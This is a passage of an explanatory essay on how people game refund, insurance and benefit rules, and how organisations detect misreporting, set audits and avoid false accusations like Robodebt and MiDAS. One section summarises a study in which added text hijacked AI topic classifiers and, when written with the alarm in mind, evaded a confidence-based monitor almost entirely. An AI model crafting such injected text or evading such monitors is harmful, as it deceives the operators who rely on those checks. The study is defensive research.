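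In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the company's mistakes by the number of different starting points that people could disguise as the same thing, though real losses could be much smaller. In the model, a company has no reason to hide a fixed refund rule, because the past versions that customers know are the same as the current one.

The airline should therefore publish what counts as too ill to fly and what evidence it accepts. It can do this without revealing which claims it will check.

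### Who pays for a stricter boundary

When the school in the earlier example raised its cutoff to 250 books, deserving families, who started with at least 150, had to spend up to $1,000 to get in. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call the cost to deserving people of being accepted the social burden. They prove that, in their model, when an institution gains by making its boundary stricter, this burden also rises.

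A rule is a heavier burden on people who have to pay more to meet it. Suppose books cost one group $10 each and another group $20, perhaps because the second group lives far from a bookshop. A place at the school is still worth $1,005, so families in the first group will buy up to 100 books and those in the second up to 50. If the school sets one cutoff at 225 books, it admits families in the first group who started with at least 125, including some who don't deserve a place. In the second group, it admits only families who started with at least 175 and turns away deserving families with 150 to 174.

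Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds more generally. They also find that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off, because the institution may respond with a stricter rule.

An organisation may not notice the burden. Qian and Yu describe an employer who could hire the same people with or without a demanding report, and who doesn't care which, because the applicants do the work of preparing it. In the extreme case, applicants spend almost as much on their reports as the jobs are worth to them, and the employer doesn't get better workers as a result.

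Narrowing the refund gap can make a burden like this harder to see. Suppose the airline pays $300 for illness and $200 for a change of plans, but requires a doctor's note for the higher amount. A sick customer who can get a note for $60 will do so and end up $40 ahead. A sick customer who would lose $150 in fees and wages to get one will say that their plans changed and take the $200. The second customer has given a false reason and received less money, and the airline's figures will show one fewer illness.

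The airline could refund the cost of the note whenever it accepts a claim. At $60 each, notes for 200 sick customers would cost $12,000. The customer who loses a day's wages would need more than the $60 refund.

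## Detecting gaming in the records

Some customers will claim an illness they didn't have, however the airline sets its payments. A single message rarely reveals a false claim, but thousands of bookings, messages and refunds may show a pattern. Nearly every such pattern also has an innocent explanation, which the airline has to rule out before it blames anyone.

### Patterns across many cases

Suppose the airline raises its illness refund from $200 to $400, and illness then goes from 30% to 36% of 1,000 monthly cancellations. Chance would rarely produce a jump that big, but it could come from a flu outbreak, an update to the front end, or sick customers who hadn't thought $200 was worth an email. To allow for flu and software changes, the airline can look at routes where the refund stayed the same. If illness rose by 4 points there, that leaves 2 of the 6 points to explain. Those 2 points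 still mix lies with true claims that nobody used to make, like some of the complications that American hospitals began recording once Medicare paid for them.

When a payment depends on a number, claims may pile up just past the cutoff, as families did on Colombia's poverty score. Under the rule that pays for a damaged suitcase only if the damage is at least $500, about as many claims should fall in the $10 below the cutoff as in the $10 above it if nobody adjusts an estimate. Each of these claims is then like a coin toss. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) runs this test on a count of 53 out of 100. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 62% of the time, so 53 claims above the cutoff would be no sign of gaming. A fair coin gives a split of 70 to 30 or worse less than once in 10,000 tries.

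The full density test doesn't depend on one choice of range. It estimates the density of claims, *f*, which is roughly the share of claims per dollar of damage, separately on each side of the cutoff. It then follows both curves to $500 and checks whether they meet:

$$\lim_{x \uparrow 500} f(x) = \lim_{x \downarrow 500} f(x)$$

The version of the test in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) fits the curves without first sorting claims into bins, but someone must still choose how far from the cutoff to look. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the test to rules with several cutoffs at once, such as a minimum amount of damage and a deadline for reporting it.

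A test that finds no jump is weak evidence of honesty. In *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (2024), Fitzgerald ran 45 of these tests on data from 36 publications, and over 44% of them could not rule out a 50% jump at the cutoff. The airline's count of 53 claims out of 100 above $500 is also weak evidence, because the true share could plausibly be as high as 63%, which would mean 70% more claims just above the cutoff than just below it.

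A clear jump can also occur without gaming. Repair shops tend to round their estimates, so estimates may cluster at $500 just as they do at $400 and $600, where there is no cutoff. A customer with $480 of damage also has no reason to file a claim, so claims just below the cutoff will be missing even if everyone tells the truth. To check this, the airline would need estimates for damaged suitcases whose owners never filed a claim.

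If the airline also sells flexible tickets, which it refunds whatever the reason for cancelling, customers who hold them gain nothing by falsely claiming to be ill. The airline can compare how often they report illness with how often standard ticket holders do. Suppose 0.4% of flexible bookings and 0.6% of standard ones are cancelled with illness given as the reason. The extra 0.2 percentage points might be false claims, but there are other possible explanations. Flexible tickets attract business travellers, who may fall ill less often than families with small children. A business traveller with a migraine may also click "change of plans" because the reason doesn't affect the refund.

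The airline should count illnesses per booking, as in this example, rather than per cancellation. Many people with standard tickets whose plans change never write in, because they would get nothing. This makes illness a larger share of the cancellations the airline hears about, even if nobody games the categories.

### Reworded and copied accounts

Customers who try again leave several versions of their story. Software that only measures how much the wording changed can't distinguish the woman with the migraine from a customer who first mentioned a party and then reported flu. The airline should compare the claims in each version and look for new ones that contradict the earlier version and appear only after a refusal. Even then, an honest customer may have got a date wrong the first time.

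Matching wording from different customers is often weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared 3,837,184 complaints published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Three in five of those from 2025 matched another complaint word for word, and a quarter of complaints since 2015 came from 204 letters. McKenna, a fraud analyst, blames "credit washers", who dispute genuine debts to get them off their credit reports. But people with real grievances also copy template letters, and two customers who use the same AI assistant may send nearly the same email. Shared details that ought to differ between strangers, such as the same temperature at the same hour, would be a stronger sign.

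It is also hard to train a detector on past suspicions. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of them. That agency was probably much quicker to suspect fraud than its rivals, which do much the same business. A detector trained on labels like these would partly learn that agency's habits.

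### Ranking agents by how strongly they game

Comparisons between groups can mislead when the groups really differ. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to account for such differences when several agents, such as health insurers, report to the same payment system.

In one of their examples, 5% of the first insurer's members have a condition, and the insurer reports it for 10%. The second insurer has sicker members, of whom 12% have the condition, and reports it for about 13.7%. The second insurer reports more illness, but the first exaggerates more. In the model, each insurer *p* chooses the reported rate *d* that gives the highest value of

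$$R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d^*_p)$$

Here *R* is the payment, *d*\*<sub>*p*</sub> is the true rate, and *c* is the cost of exaggerating. The number *λ*<sub>*p*</sub> measures how strongly that cost deters the insurer, so a lower *λ*<sub>*p*</sub> means more gaming. If the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, each insurer adds 1/(2*λ*<sub>*p*</sub>) to the true rate. With *λ* at 10 and 30, this gives the 5 and 1.7 points in the example.

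An outsider sees only the reported rates, 10% and 13.7%. Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can work out *λ* from such figures without knowing the true rates, because a high reported rate could reflect sick members. But an outsider can rank the insurers by comparing what each would have reported about the same people. The first insurer would have reported a rate of 17% for the second insurer's members, instead of 13.7%, so the first games more.

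The method treats each agent like a treatment in a medical trial and estimates the effect of switching from one to another:

1. For each patient, record their characteristics, their insurer and whether the insurer reported the diagnosis.
2. Train a model to predict the report from the characteristics and the insurer.
3. For patients the model hasn't seen, predict what each insurer would have reported.
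4. Average the difference between each pair of insurers.
5. Sort the insurers by these differences.

This method works only under strong assumptions. All the insurers must face the same payment rule and the same basic costs of exaggerating, and they must never underreport illness. The data must include every characteristic that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and their health. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of being with each insurer. The method attributes every remaining difference to gaming, so an insurer that diagnoses people more carefully appears to be gaming.

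Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents and 500 cases each. When the agents' populations differed a lot, the best version found 86% of the five worst offenders within seven audits. A standard method that looks for unusual cases found 52%, and picking seven agents at random would find 35% on average. When the populations were alike, the advantage disappeared. Ranking agents by their payments alone did worse than chance when the populations differed most. The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so real results would probably be worse.

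The case study on real records is much less convincing. It used the records of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each US state as an agent. The model used people's details and diagnoses from 2018 to predict whether they would have a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. Since nobody knew which states gamed most, the researchers compared their ranking of the states with 104 state healthcare statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits the hospital studies. But those five correlations were only 0.22 to 0.29, and only one passed the usual 5% significance test. With 104 comparisons, about five would pass by chance. Doctors in traditional Medicare also have little to gain from an extra diagnosis.

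The airline can't rank individual customers like this, because someone who has made one claim has no rate to compare. It could rank agents that handle many customers, such as travel agencies or firms that file refund claims. It would need each customer's age, route, season and type of trip, since an agency that sells to retired people will see more illness. It would also need many cases, because if two agencies each have 500 cancellations and a true illness share of 30%, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 6 points.

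### Looking for the effects of a true report

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of claims that are false, which a ranking doesn't show. The method relies on the fact that a false entry doesn't have the effects of a true one. For example, typing the code for a serious disease into a healthy person's record doesn't raise their risk of death, as having the disease would.

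Suppose a disease raises the yearly risk of death from 2% to 12%, and an insurer reports it for 1,000 members, 300 of whom don't have it. Over a year, 84 of the 700 sick members die, and so do 6 of the 300 healthy ones. That makes 90 deaths, or 9%, which is 7 points above the normal 2%. If every report were true, the death rate would be 10 points above normal. Dividing the 3-point shortfall by 10 gives the share of false reports, 30%.

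The general formula allows for people who differ in how dangerous the disease is to them:

$$\text{false share} = \frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'}$$

The effect the disease should have on the people reported to have it, *τ*′, comes from honest records. The effect that appears in the insurer's own records is *τ*. The last term, *δ*′, is the effect the disease would have on people who aren't reported to have it. The formula includes it because the people falsely reported to have the disease actually belong to that healthy group.

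To use it, an analyst needs records from a setting where nobody gained by misreporting. The analyst uses these records to estimate how the effect varies with age, sex and earlier diagnoses, does the same with the insurer's records, and averages the results over the right people. As with the ranking method, the data must include everything that affects both the disease and the risk of death. The disease must be equally dangerous to similar people in both sets of records. The insurer must report every true case, and its false reports must fall at random among people without the disease.

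Zapzalka and colleagues first tried this on simulated loan applicants, some of whom lied about having a job, using the ages, education and other details of 30,000 real credit card customers. When 20% of the reported jobs were false, the estimates averaged close to 20%, even when many applicants had really found work. A method that looks for unusual records failed, because a false "employed" looks the same as a true one. The estimates became much less precise when having a job had little effect on the outcome.

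The researchers then studied people who had moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer, using death during the year as the outcome. These people's earlier diagnoses came from a period when nobody was paid for adding codes, and their new ones came from the private insurer. The estimated share of false reports was close to zero, as expected, for two diagnoses that earned insurers nothing, and clearly above zero for two that did pay, one of which was malnutrition. For one paid diagnosis, the researchers also looked at five insurers separately and found estimates clearly above zero for two of them.

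The comparison with unpaid diagnoses is a good check, but it misses one innocent explanation. An insurer that screens more people finds milder cases, which raise the risk of death less, so the method would count some true reports as false. Unpaid diagnoses wouldn't reveal this mistake, because insurers have little reason to screen for them.

This approach suits customers who make only one claim, because it pools claims across customers. The airline needs honest records and a consequence of illness that it can observe. One possible consequence is that sick people rarely take another flight straight away. Suppose that among flexible-ticket holders who cancel, 1% of those who were ill and 21% of those whose plans changed fly with the airline within three days of the cancelled flight. If 7% of the people who claim illness on standard tickets fly again that soon, about 30% of their claims are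 false.

With 1,000 illness claims, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, even if the 1% and 21% were exact. If only 5% of people with changed plans flew again so soon, the margin would be about 23 points. The estimate would also be too low if liars avoided the airline for a few days because they knew a new booking would look odd. The estimate gives only a total, and a new booking doesn't show that a particular customer lied, because someone with a real stomach bug can be well enough to fly two days later.

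### Model confidence as a warning

To judge a single claim, the airline has little more than the message and the front end's answer. If the front end is a typed decision model, the airline could also flag the claim when the model's highest probability is low.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested such an alarm on five systems that sorted news articles by topic. They added text to the articles to push each system towards a wrong topic. On four of the five systems, a randomly chosen hijacked answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one 86–90% of the time. They then set the alarm to go off for at most 5% of a sample of clean articles. On the three systems accessed through a provider's servers, the alarm missed 51–70% of the answers hijacked by a simple added note. These figures are rough, and the margins of error for individual systems reached as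 low as 21% and as high as 100%. When the researchers wrote the note with the alarm in mind, the alarm missed 99–100% of the hijacked answers.

Ranking answers by confidence can separate hijacked answers from most clean ones and still make a bad alarm, because most clean answers are almost certain. Suppose 90 of 100 clean answers have a top probability of 99%, the other ten are between 60% and 78%, and every hijacked answer is at 80%. The hijacked answers rank below 90% of the clean ones. But if the alarm may flag at most five clean answers, its threshold can be no higher than 78%, so it misses every hijacked answer.

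The researchers also tried giving the article to another model and rewording the question for the same model, but neither check helped much. When the note was written to avoid setting off the alarm, both checks almost always produced the same wrong topic.

The experiment didn't include lies, which would probably be even harder to catch by looking for low confidence. The probability depends on how well a message fits a category, and a short, clear lie about a fever fits "illness" better than a message from a sick customer who writes mainly about her ruined holiday. The alarm could therefore flag the sick customer's message and miss the lie. Low confidence is more useful for finding unclear messages, where a follow-up question would help both the customer and the airline.

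### Why AI writing is not evidence of a false claim

The airline might also buy software that estimates whether an AI assistant wrote a message. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the customer was ill, since an assistant can write up a real fever as easily as an invented one. Detecting an assistant is evidence of dishonesty only if dishonest customers use assistants more than honest ones do, and even then the evidence is often weak. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and assistants write 60% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. Out of 100,000 claims, assistants then write 3,000 false and 38,000 true ones. A claim written by an assistant therefore has a 7.3% chance of being false, compared with 5% for all claims.

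People have good reasons to get help with writing. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran an AI detector over 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB. The share that was very likely AI-written rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. It rose first in areas where more people speak a language other than English at home.

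Companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the likely AI complaints and 39.9% of the likely human ones. The two groups of writers may have had different problems, so Shin and colleagues used local differences in internet access and home language to isolate the effect of the writing. They estimated this effect at 6.9 percentage points, assuming that those local differences affect outcomes only by changing who uses AI. They found no sign that the differences affected outcomes before ChatGPT. The people who used AI also seem to have been those who would have done worse without it.

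In three experiments with 1,010 people in total, participants read either original complaints or versions edited by ChatGPT, with the facts unchanged. They rated compensation as 0.2 to 0.3 points more likely for the edited versions on a seven-point scale. So AI help can change a decision without any false claim, and an airline that distrusted polished messages would often distrust people who needed help to describe a true case.

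Detectors also make mistakes about who wrote a text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT, and the detectors very rarely labelled one "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, its false alarm rate rose about tenfold. Many customers probably write a draft and have an assistant tidy it, so an airline should expect many mixed texts.

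Refund requests are also short. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single cutoff produces very different false-alarm rates across kinds of text, and recommends against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites the detection company Turnitin, which reported significantly different false-alarm rates for native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most emails about a missed flight are shorter than that. The same paper points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, while an AI detector gives only a label and a score. A customer flagged by a detector would therefore have no way to contest the result.

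### How customers respond to a detector

Customers may change how they write once they know about a detector. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models people who decide how much of a text to leave to AI and how much effort to put into removing what the detector looks for. The paper proves that a detector can make some people use AI more.

This can happen when people's own writing also triggers the detector. In the table's invented example, a customer wants a persuasive message without spending long on it. Removing stock phrases takes 4 points of effort if the customer wrote the draft and 6 if an AI wrote it.

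| | Customer writes it | AI writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful content | 8 | 10 |
| Harm from stock phrases | −1 | −5 |
| Effort of writing | −1 | 0 |
| Total without a detector | 6 | 5 |
| Total with a detector, after removing the phrases | 8 − 1 − 4 = 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The customer does better to write the message without AI if there is no detector. If there is one, the customer has to clean up either draft, and the AI draft is better once the stock phrases are gone. A harsher penalty for detection doesn't change this, because the customer avoids detection in both cases.

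Detectors can also make texts worse. If removing the signs of AI takes too much effort, people may add typing errors on purpose, or use AI less and lose the clear structure it would have given their writing. The airline could then get more rambling messages with missing dates, which the front end is more likely to misread.

In the model, whatever a detector looks for becomes more common when AI arrives and less common once people know about the detector. Jagadeesan and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer science abstracts. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier three-year periods. Writers may have started avoiding words that sounded like AI, or newer models may have used them less. Either way, a detector that relied on those words would have become less useful.

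The model is simple, and it assumes that people know exactly where the detector's cutoff is. Most airline customers won't know this, but they could use an assistant that rewrites a message until a public detector accepts it.

### When most flagged claims are honest

Suppose the airline does find a detector that responds to gaming itself. It catches 80% of gamed requests (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of honest ones (its specificity). If 5% of 100,000 requests are gamed, the results are:

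| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 8,750 | 91,250 | 100,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 8,750 flagged requests, or 46%, are gamed. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of honest customers, but there are so many honest customers that these false flags outnumber the gamed requests it catches. If the airline refused every flagged request, it would wrongly refuse 4,750 people and still miss 1,000 gamed requests, so it needs some way to check the flagged ones.

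With a share *b* of gamed requests, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the share of flagged requests that are gamed is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

The share of flagged requests that are gamed falls to 14% if only 1% of all requests are gamed, and rises to 80% if 20% are. The airline can make the same detector more useful by running it only on illness claims that rest on the customer's word, where gaming is likely to be more common. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would also increase the share, from 46% to 81%, but the airline would need a large set of requests it knew to be honest to measure that difference in specificity.

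Requiring two signals before flagging a request would work well if the detectors made their mistakes independently, but that is unlikely. If a second detector were just as good and its mistakes were independent, the two would agree on 3,200 gamed requests and about 240 honest ones, so 93% of those flagged would be gamed. But a sick customer who writes in a second language, borrows sentences from a template and contradicts herself about a date could set off several detectors at once.

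## Setting audits and penalties without punishing honest customers

A detector that wrongly flags a sick customer does little harm if someone checks her claim properly before the airline acts on the flag. The airline still has to decide which claims to check, what counts as proof, and how to treat customers it catches making false claims.

### Random audits first

The airline should start by auditing random claims. In the earlier example, 46% of flagged requests involved gaming, compared with 5% of all requests. A manager who audited only flagged requests might conclude that almost half of customers cheat, and would never see the 1,000 gamed requests that the detector missed.

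Suppose the airline picks 400 of last year's illness claims by lottery. Staff ask each customer for whatever evidence they have, contact any clinic the customer names and look for other bookings. They find support for 360 claims and none for the other 40, so 10% are unsupported. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 points either way, so the rate for all illness claims is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 audits.

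A customer who can't support a claim may still be telling the truth. The woman with the migraine spent the day in bed and may have nothing to show for it. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, has the same problem. Officials classed $31.1 billion of its 2024 payments, or 5.1% of the total, as improper. But Sellers Dorsey's *CRUSH RFI Submission Summary* (2026) reports that 74% of that sum was improper only because documents were missing. That leaves about 1.3% of payments with some other fault, and not all of those were fraud either.

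The airline should therefore count contradicted claims separately. Perhaps 8 of the 40 customers took a different flight on the day they said they were too ill to travel. That is 2% of the sample, give or take 1.4 points. The other 32 may or may not have been honest, and a few of the 360 supported claims may rest on forged notes.

Most of the people in a random audit will be honest, so the airline should pay each claim before asking questions about it. It should also tell these customers that it chose their claims at random.

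### A price on each false answer

Random audits measure gaming. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study how much auditing is worthwhile, using a model in which a company chooses its classifier and its audit rates together. Without audits, a company has to give little weight to any answer that people can easily fake. The school in the earlier example could get around this by demanding more books than undeserving families would buy. The airline can't do that with illness, because no claim of illness is stronger than "too ill to fly". They find that audits are most valuable for answers like this, which are informative and easy to fake but have an upper limit.

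In their model, an audit puts a price on each fakeable answer. In the airline's terms, the average price of faking answer *j* is

$$c_j + p_j\,(G + F)$$

where *c<sub>j</sub>* is the claim cost and *p<sub>j</sub>* the detection probability for that answer. A dishonest customer picks the cheapest false answer, and gives up if even that one costs more than it gains.

Suppose the airline also refunds $400 after a death in the family, and anyone caught making a false claim loses the refund and pays a $100 penalty. Inventing an illness takes effort worth $10, and the airline catches 20% of such lies, so the expected cost of the lie is $110. Inventing a death costs $60, because it takes more trouble and most people hate doing it, but the airline catches only 5%, so the expected cost is $85. If the airline raises detection to 78% for illness alone, liars will switch to claiming a death. To deter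 both lies, it also needs to catch 68% of false bereavement claims.

With a handful of refund reasons, the airline can work out the best combination exactly. The problem becomes NP-hard when there are many answers, different people can fake different sets of them, and the company has a fixed number of inspections. Stopping one person may then require checking several answers together, and the company doesn't have enough inspections to cover every combination. If the company can instead buy as many inspections as it likes at a fixed price, and counts only the lies it prevents, an efficient method exists.

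### Why some gaming should remain

Some customers have more to lose than others if they are caught lying. Suppose 300 customers a month are really ill and another 200 would lie if it paid. Of those 200, 180 each have a frequent-flyer account worth $1,200 that the airline would close if it caught them, while 20 will never fly with the airline again and would lose only the refund. With a claim cost of $10, the account holders stop lying when the detection probability reaches about 24%, but the other 20 don't stop until it reaches 97.5%.

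Suppose each check costs $50 and always exposes a lie. If the airline checks 25% of claims, the account holders stay honest and it receives 320 claims. It spends $4,000 on 80 checks and loses $6,000 to the 15 liars it misses, for a total of $10,000. The airline is better off paying those 15 false refunds than checking 97.5% of claims, which would stop all the lying but cost about $14,600 and put 292 sick customers through a check instead of 75.

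Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove the general version of this. A single audit rate deters the people with the most to lose, but at some point deterring the rest costs more than it is worth. Gaming that remains at that point doesn't mean the audits have failed.

Checks are also sometimes wrong. Assume that a check wrongly accuses 4% of the honest customers it covers, and that everybody who might lie faces a $100 penalty. At a 78% audit rate, the airline wrongly accuses about 9 of the 300 sick customers each month. At 100% it accuses 12, and the extra checks deter nobody because lying was already unprofitable at 78%. In the model, welfare is therefore highest at the lowest audit rate that deters gaming, provided that the deterrence is worth more than the wrongful accusations it requires.

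Real customers differ in how willing they are to lie, so they won't all stop at the same audit rate. The airline could raise its rate in steps until new random audits no longer show a useful fall in false claims.

### Rare checks and harsh penalties

The airline can get the same deterrence from many checks with a small penalty as from a few checks with a huge penalty. This table uses the same 300 sick customers and 4% error rate.

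| Penalty | Claims to check | Honest customers wrongly accused each month | Loss to each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 78% | 9.4 | $500 |
| $400 | 49% | 5.9 | $800 |
| $3,500 | 10% | 1.2 | $3,900 |

A company that cares only about its own costs will prefer the last row, because it requires the fewest checks and annoys the fewest people. Honest customers lose about $4,700 in total in every row. But losing $3,900 over a migraine is probably much more than eight times as bad as losing $500. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the last row does almost eight times as much total harm as the first.

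Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare the company with a social planner who counts this harm. The company chooses the harshest penalty the law allows and as little detection as it can get away with. The planner checks more and punishes less. When harm grows with the square of the loss, the planner's ideal gap between getting away with a lie and getting caught is

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\frac{2(q\alpha + k)}{\kappa q\alpha}}$$

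Here *q* is the share of honest applicants, *α* is the rate at which checks wrongly accuse them, *k* is the cost of checking and *κ* is the weight on the harm. The profit from lying doesn't appear in the formula. If that profit doubles, the planner doubles the checks and leaves this gap unchanged.

The model assumes that people know the audit rate and respond to the average result. An airline customer who has never heard of the $3,500 penalty won't be deterred by it, but may still have to pay it.

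### Whom to audit

Estornell and colleagues divide reports into those that must be true, those that must be false and those that are "suspicious". A report is suspicious if it could have come from someone who gained by lying, even if it looks innocent. When everyone who qualifies gets the benefit, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability.

Suppose the airline has 500 illness claims, a clinic has directly confirmed 60 of them, and the airline has time for 100 audits. Each of the other 440 claims should have a 23% chance of being audited. If the airline checks flu more often than migraine, liars will claim migraines, since one word is as easy to type as the other. Equal rates are no longer ideal when some lies are harder to tell than others, as in the bereavement example.

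The airline can check flagged claims more often, but every claim that depends on the customer's word should have a minimum chance of a random check.

This policy requires finding the reports that must be true, which can be NP-hard because known facts can rule out false answers in complicated ways. An airline with a clinic's confirmation in its records doesn't have this difficulty. Audits are also harder to design when the number of places is fixed, as with homes for homeless people, because each applicant's chances depend on what everybody else reports.

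Even then, random audits can deter lying if the penalty is large enough. For example, if an agency has 50 homes to allocate and the penalty is worth twice as much as a home, auditing 17 of the 50 winners at random is enough to make lying unprofitable.

### Medicare's audits and the courts

Medicare's audits of private insurers check the diagnoses an insurer submitted against patients' medical records. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members under one contract. Auditors review a random sample of 200 and find an average overpayment of $300 per member. The overpayments in the sample total $60,000, but the same average across the whole contract would come to $15 million.

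A 2023 rule let Medicare project audit errors beyond the sample and demand the larger sum that resulted. The rule was expected to recover $4.7 billion by 2032, according to RISE's *Federal judge vacates 2023 RADV final rule*. On 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck it down on procedural grounds. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) describes the ruling as the latest step in a 15-year dispute. Audits of about 550 contracts for 2019 were already under way. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* explains that they had to continue without such projections.

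For the insurer in the example, a false code then has only a 0.4% chance of turning up in the audit. Even if it does, the insurer only pays back the money, so the audit deters almost nothing. Medicare had planned to audit every contract every year, and Mintz (2025) questioned whether that would be a good use of public money under the ruling. Officials went ahead, and in January 2026 they expected to start the audits for 2020 by February and still planned to buy AI tools for the work (EY, 2026).

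The government appealed in November 2025. Georgetown Law's case page for *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* lists briefs up to 27 May 2026 and no decision. On 16 November 2026 Medicare proposed new audit rules, which it thinks could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year. The public can comment on them until 19 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The rules are part of a wider package that would also make insurers report doctors they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

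*Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that federal auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years. A month earlier, Villages Health, a Florida medical group that Humana now owns, agreed to a $542 million settlement. The Justice Department said the group had made up diagnosis codes (Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). Auditors can find that the records don't support a code, but accusing someone of inventing it requires evidence about what people knew and did.

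In a dispute with a travel agency that files thousands of claims, the airline could extrapolate from an audited sample to the rest of the agency's claims, if their contract allows it. It should never do this to individual customers, because a 10% error rate in a sample doesn't show whether a particular person outside the sample lied.

### False accusations in Michigan and Australia

In October 2013 Michigan introduced software called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefits. One of its checks spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks. If somebody worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits, the averages made it look as though they had hidden wages while claiming.

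The software sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could find that they had committed fraud if they didn't respond within ten days. The state then demanded that they repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount of those benefits and 12% interest. It took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to staff involvement. But having a person review a case after the software has labelled it as fraud is clearly not enough protection. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to another $20 million settlement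 after Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants sue for damages.

Australia made a similar mistake between 2015 and 2019, in the scheme known as Robodebt. Officials divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then truthfully reported no income while on benefits seemed to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. The government told people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

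Early in the scheme, about a fifth of the people who received letters turned out to owe nothing after explaining their income. That figure is much too low, because it leaves out many others who couldn't find their payslips or just paid. The government eventually accepted that it could not legally base a debt on averaging alone. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

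The Australian government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. By then, a Royal Commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

In both places, officials treated a mismatch between two sets of figures as proof. The airline would do the same if it fined every customer who reported an illness and booked another flight within three days.

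### The law on lying to a machine

Customers may not realise that a false statement to software can be fraud in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. Section 2(5) covers statements submitted to a system or device that receives or responds to communications, with or without human intervention. Older English offences required deceiving a human mind.

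Germany and Australia have closed the same gap. Germany has had a separate offence of computer fraud since 1986, and Australia's federal criminal code counts it as deception when a person makes a computer respond in a way they have no authority to cause.

A healthy customer who invents a fever to get $400 could therefore be committing fraud even if the front end rejects the claim. The offence requires the customer to know that the statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading. Somebody who honestly repeats an AI assistant's mistake, like the cruise passenger with the ring, lacks that knowledge.

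Reframing is harder to prosecute. Arguing that a slight cold should count as an illness is an opinion about the rule, which the airline can reject. Leaving out the party is a borderline case. Silence alone is usually fraud only if the person has a legal duty to speak, but "I missed the flight because I was ill" implies that the illness was the reason. Asking customers directly about other changes to the trip makes the legal position much clearer.

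### Penalties an ordinary company can use

An airline can refuse a claim, ask for a refund back, close a loyalty account or stop doing business with the customer. In serious cases it can sue or go to the police. Unlike Michigan, it can't impose a penalty of four times the refund. Its contract might include a fee for false claims, but English courts won't enforce a charge that is out of all proportion to the company's legitimate interest, and consumer law also protects people from unfair terms.

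Even for defrauding private health insurers in the US, civil penalties typically go no further than returning the money and losing future coverage (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025, *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*). Federal programmes have stronger laws, under which a doctor can be liable for recklessness without intending to deceive anyone. An airline shouldn't apply the recklessness standard to customers, who may never have read its definition of illness.

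For somebody who flies once, the realistic penalty is therefore close to zero, and threatening letters don't change this much.

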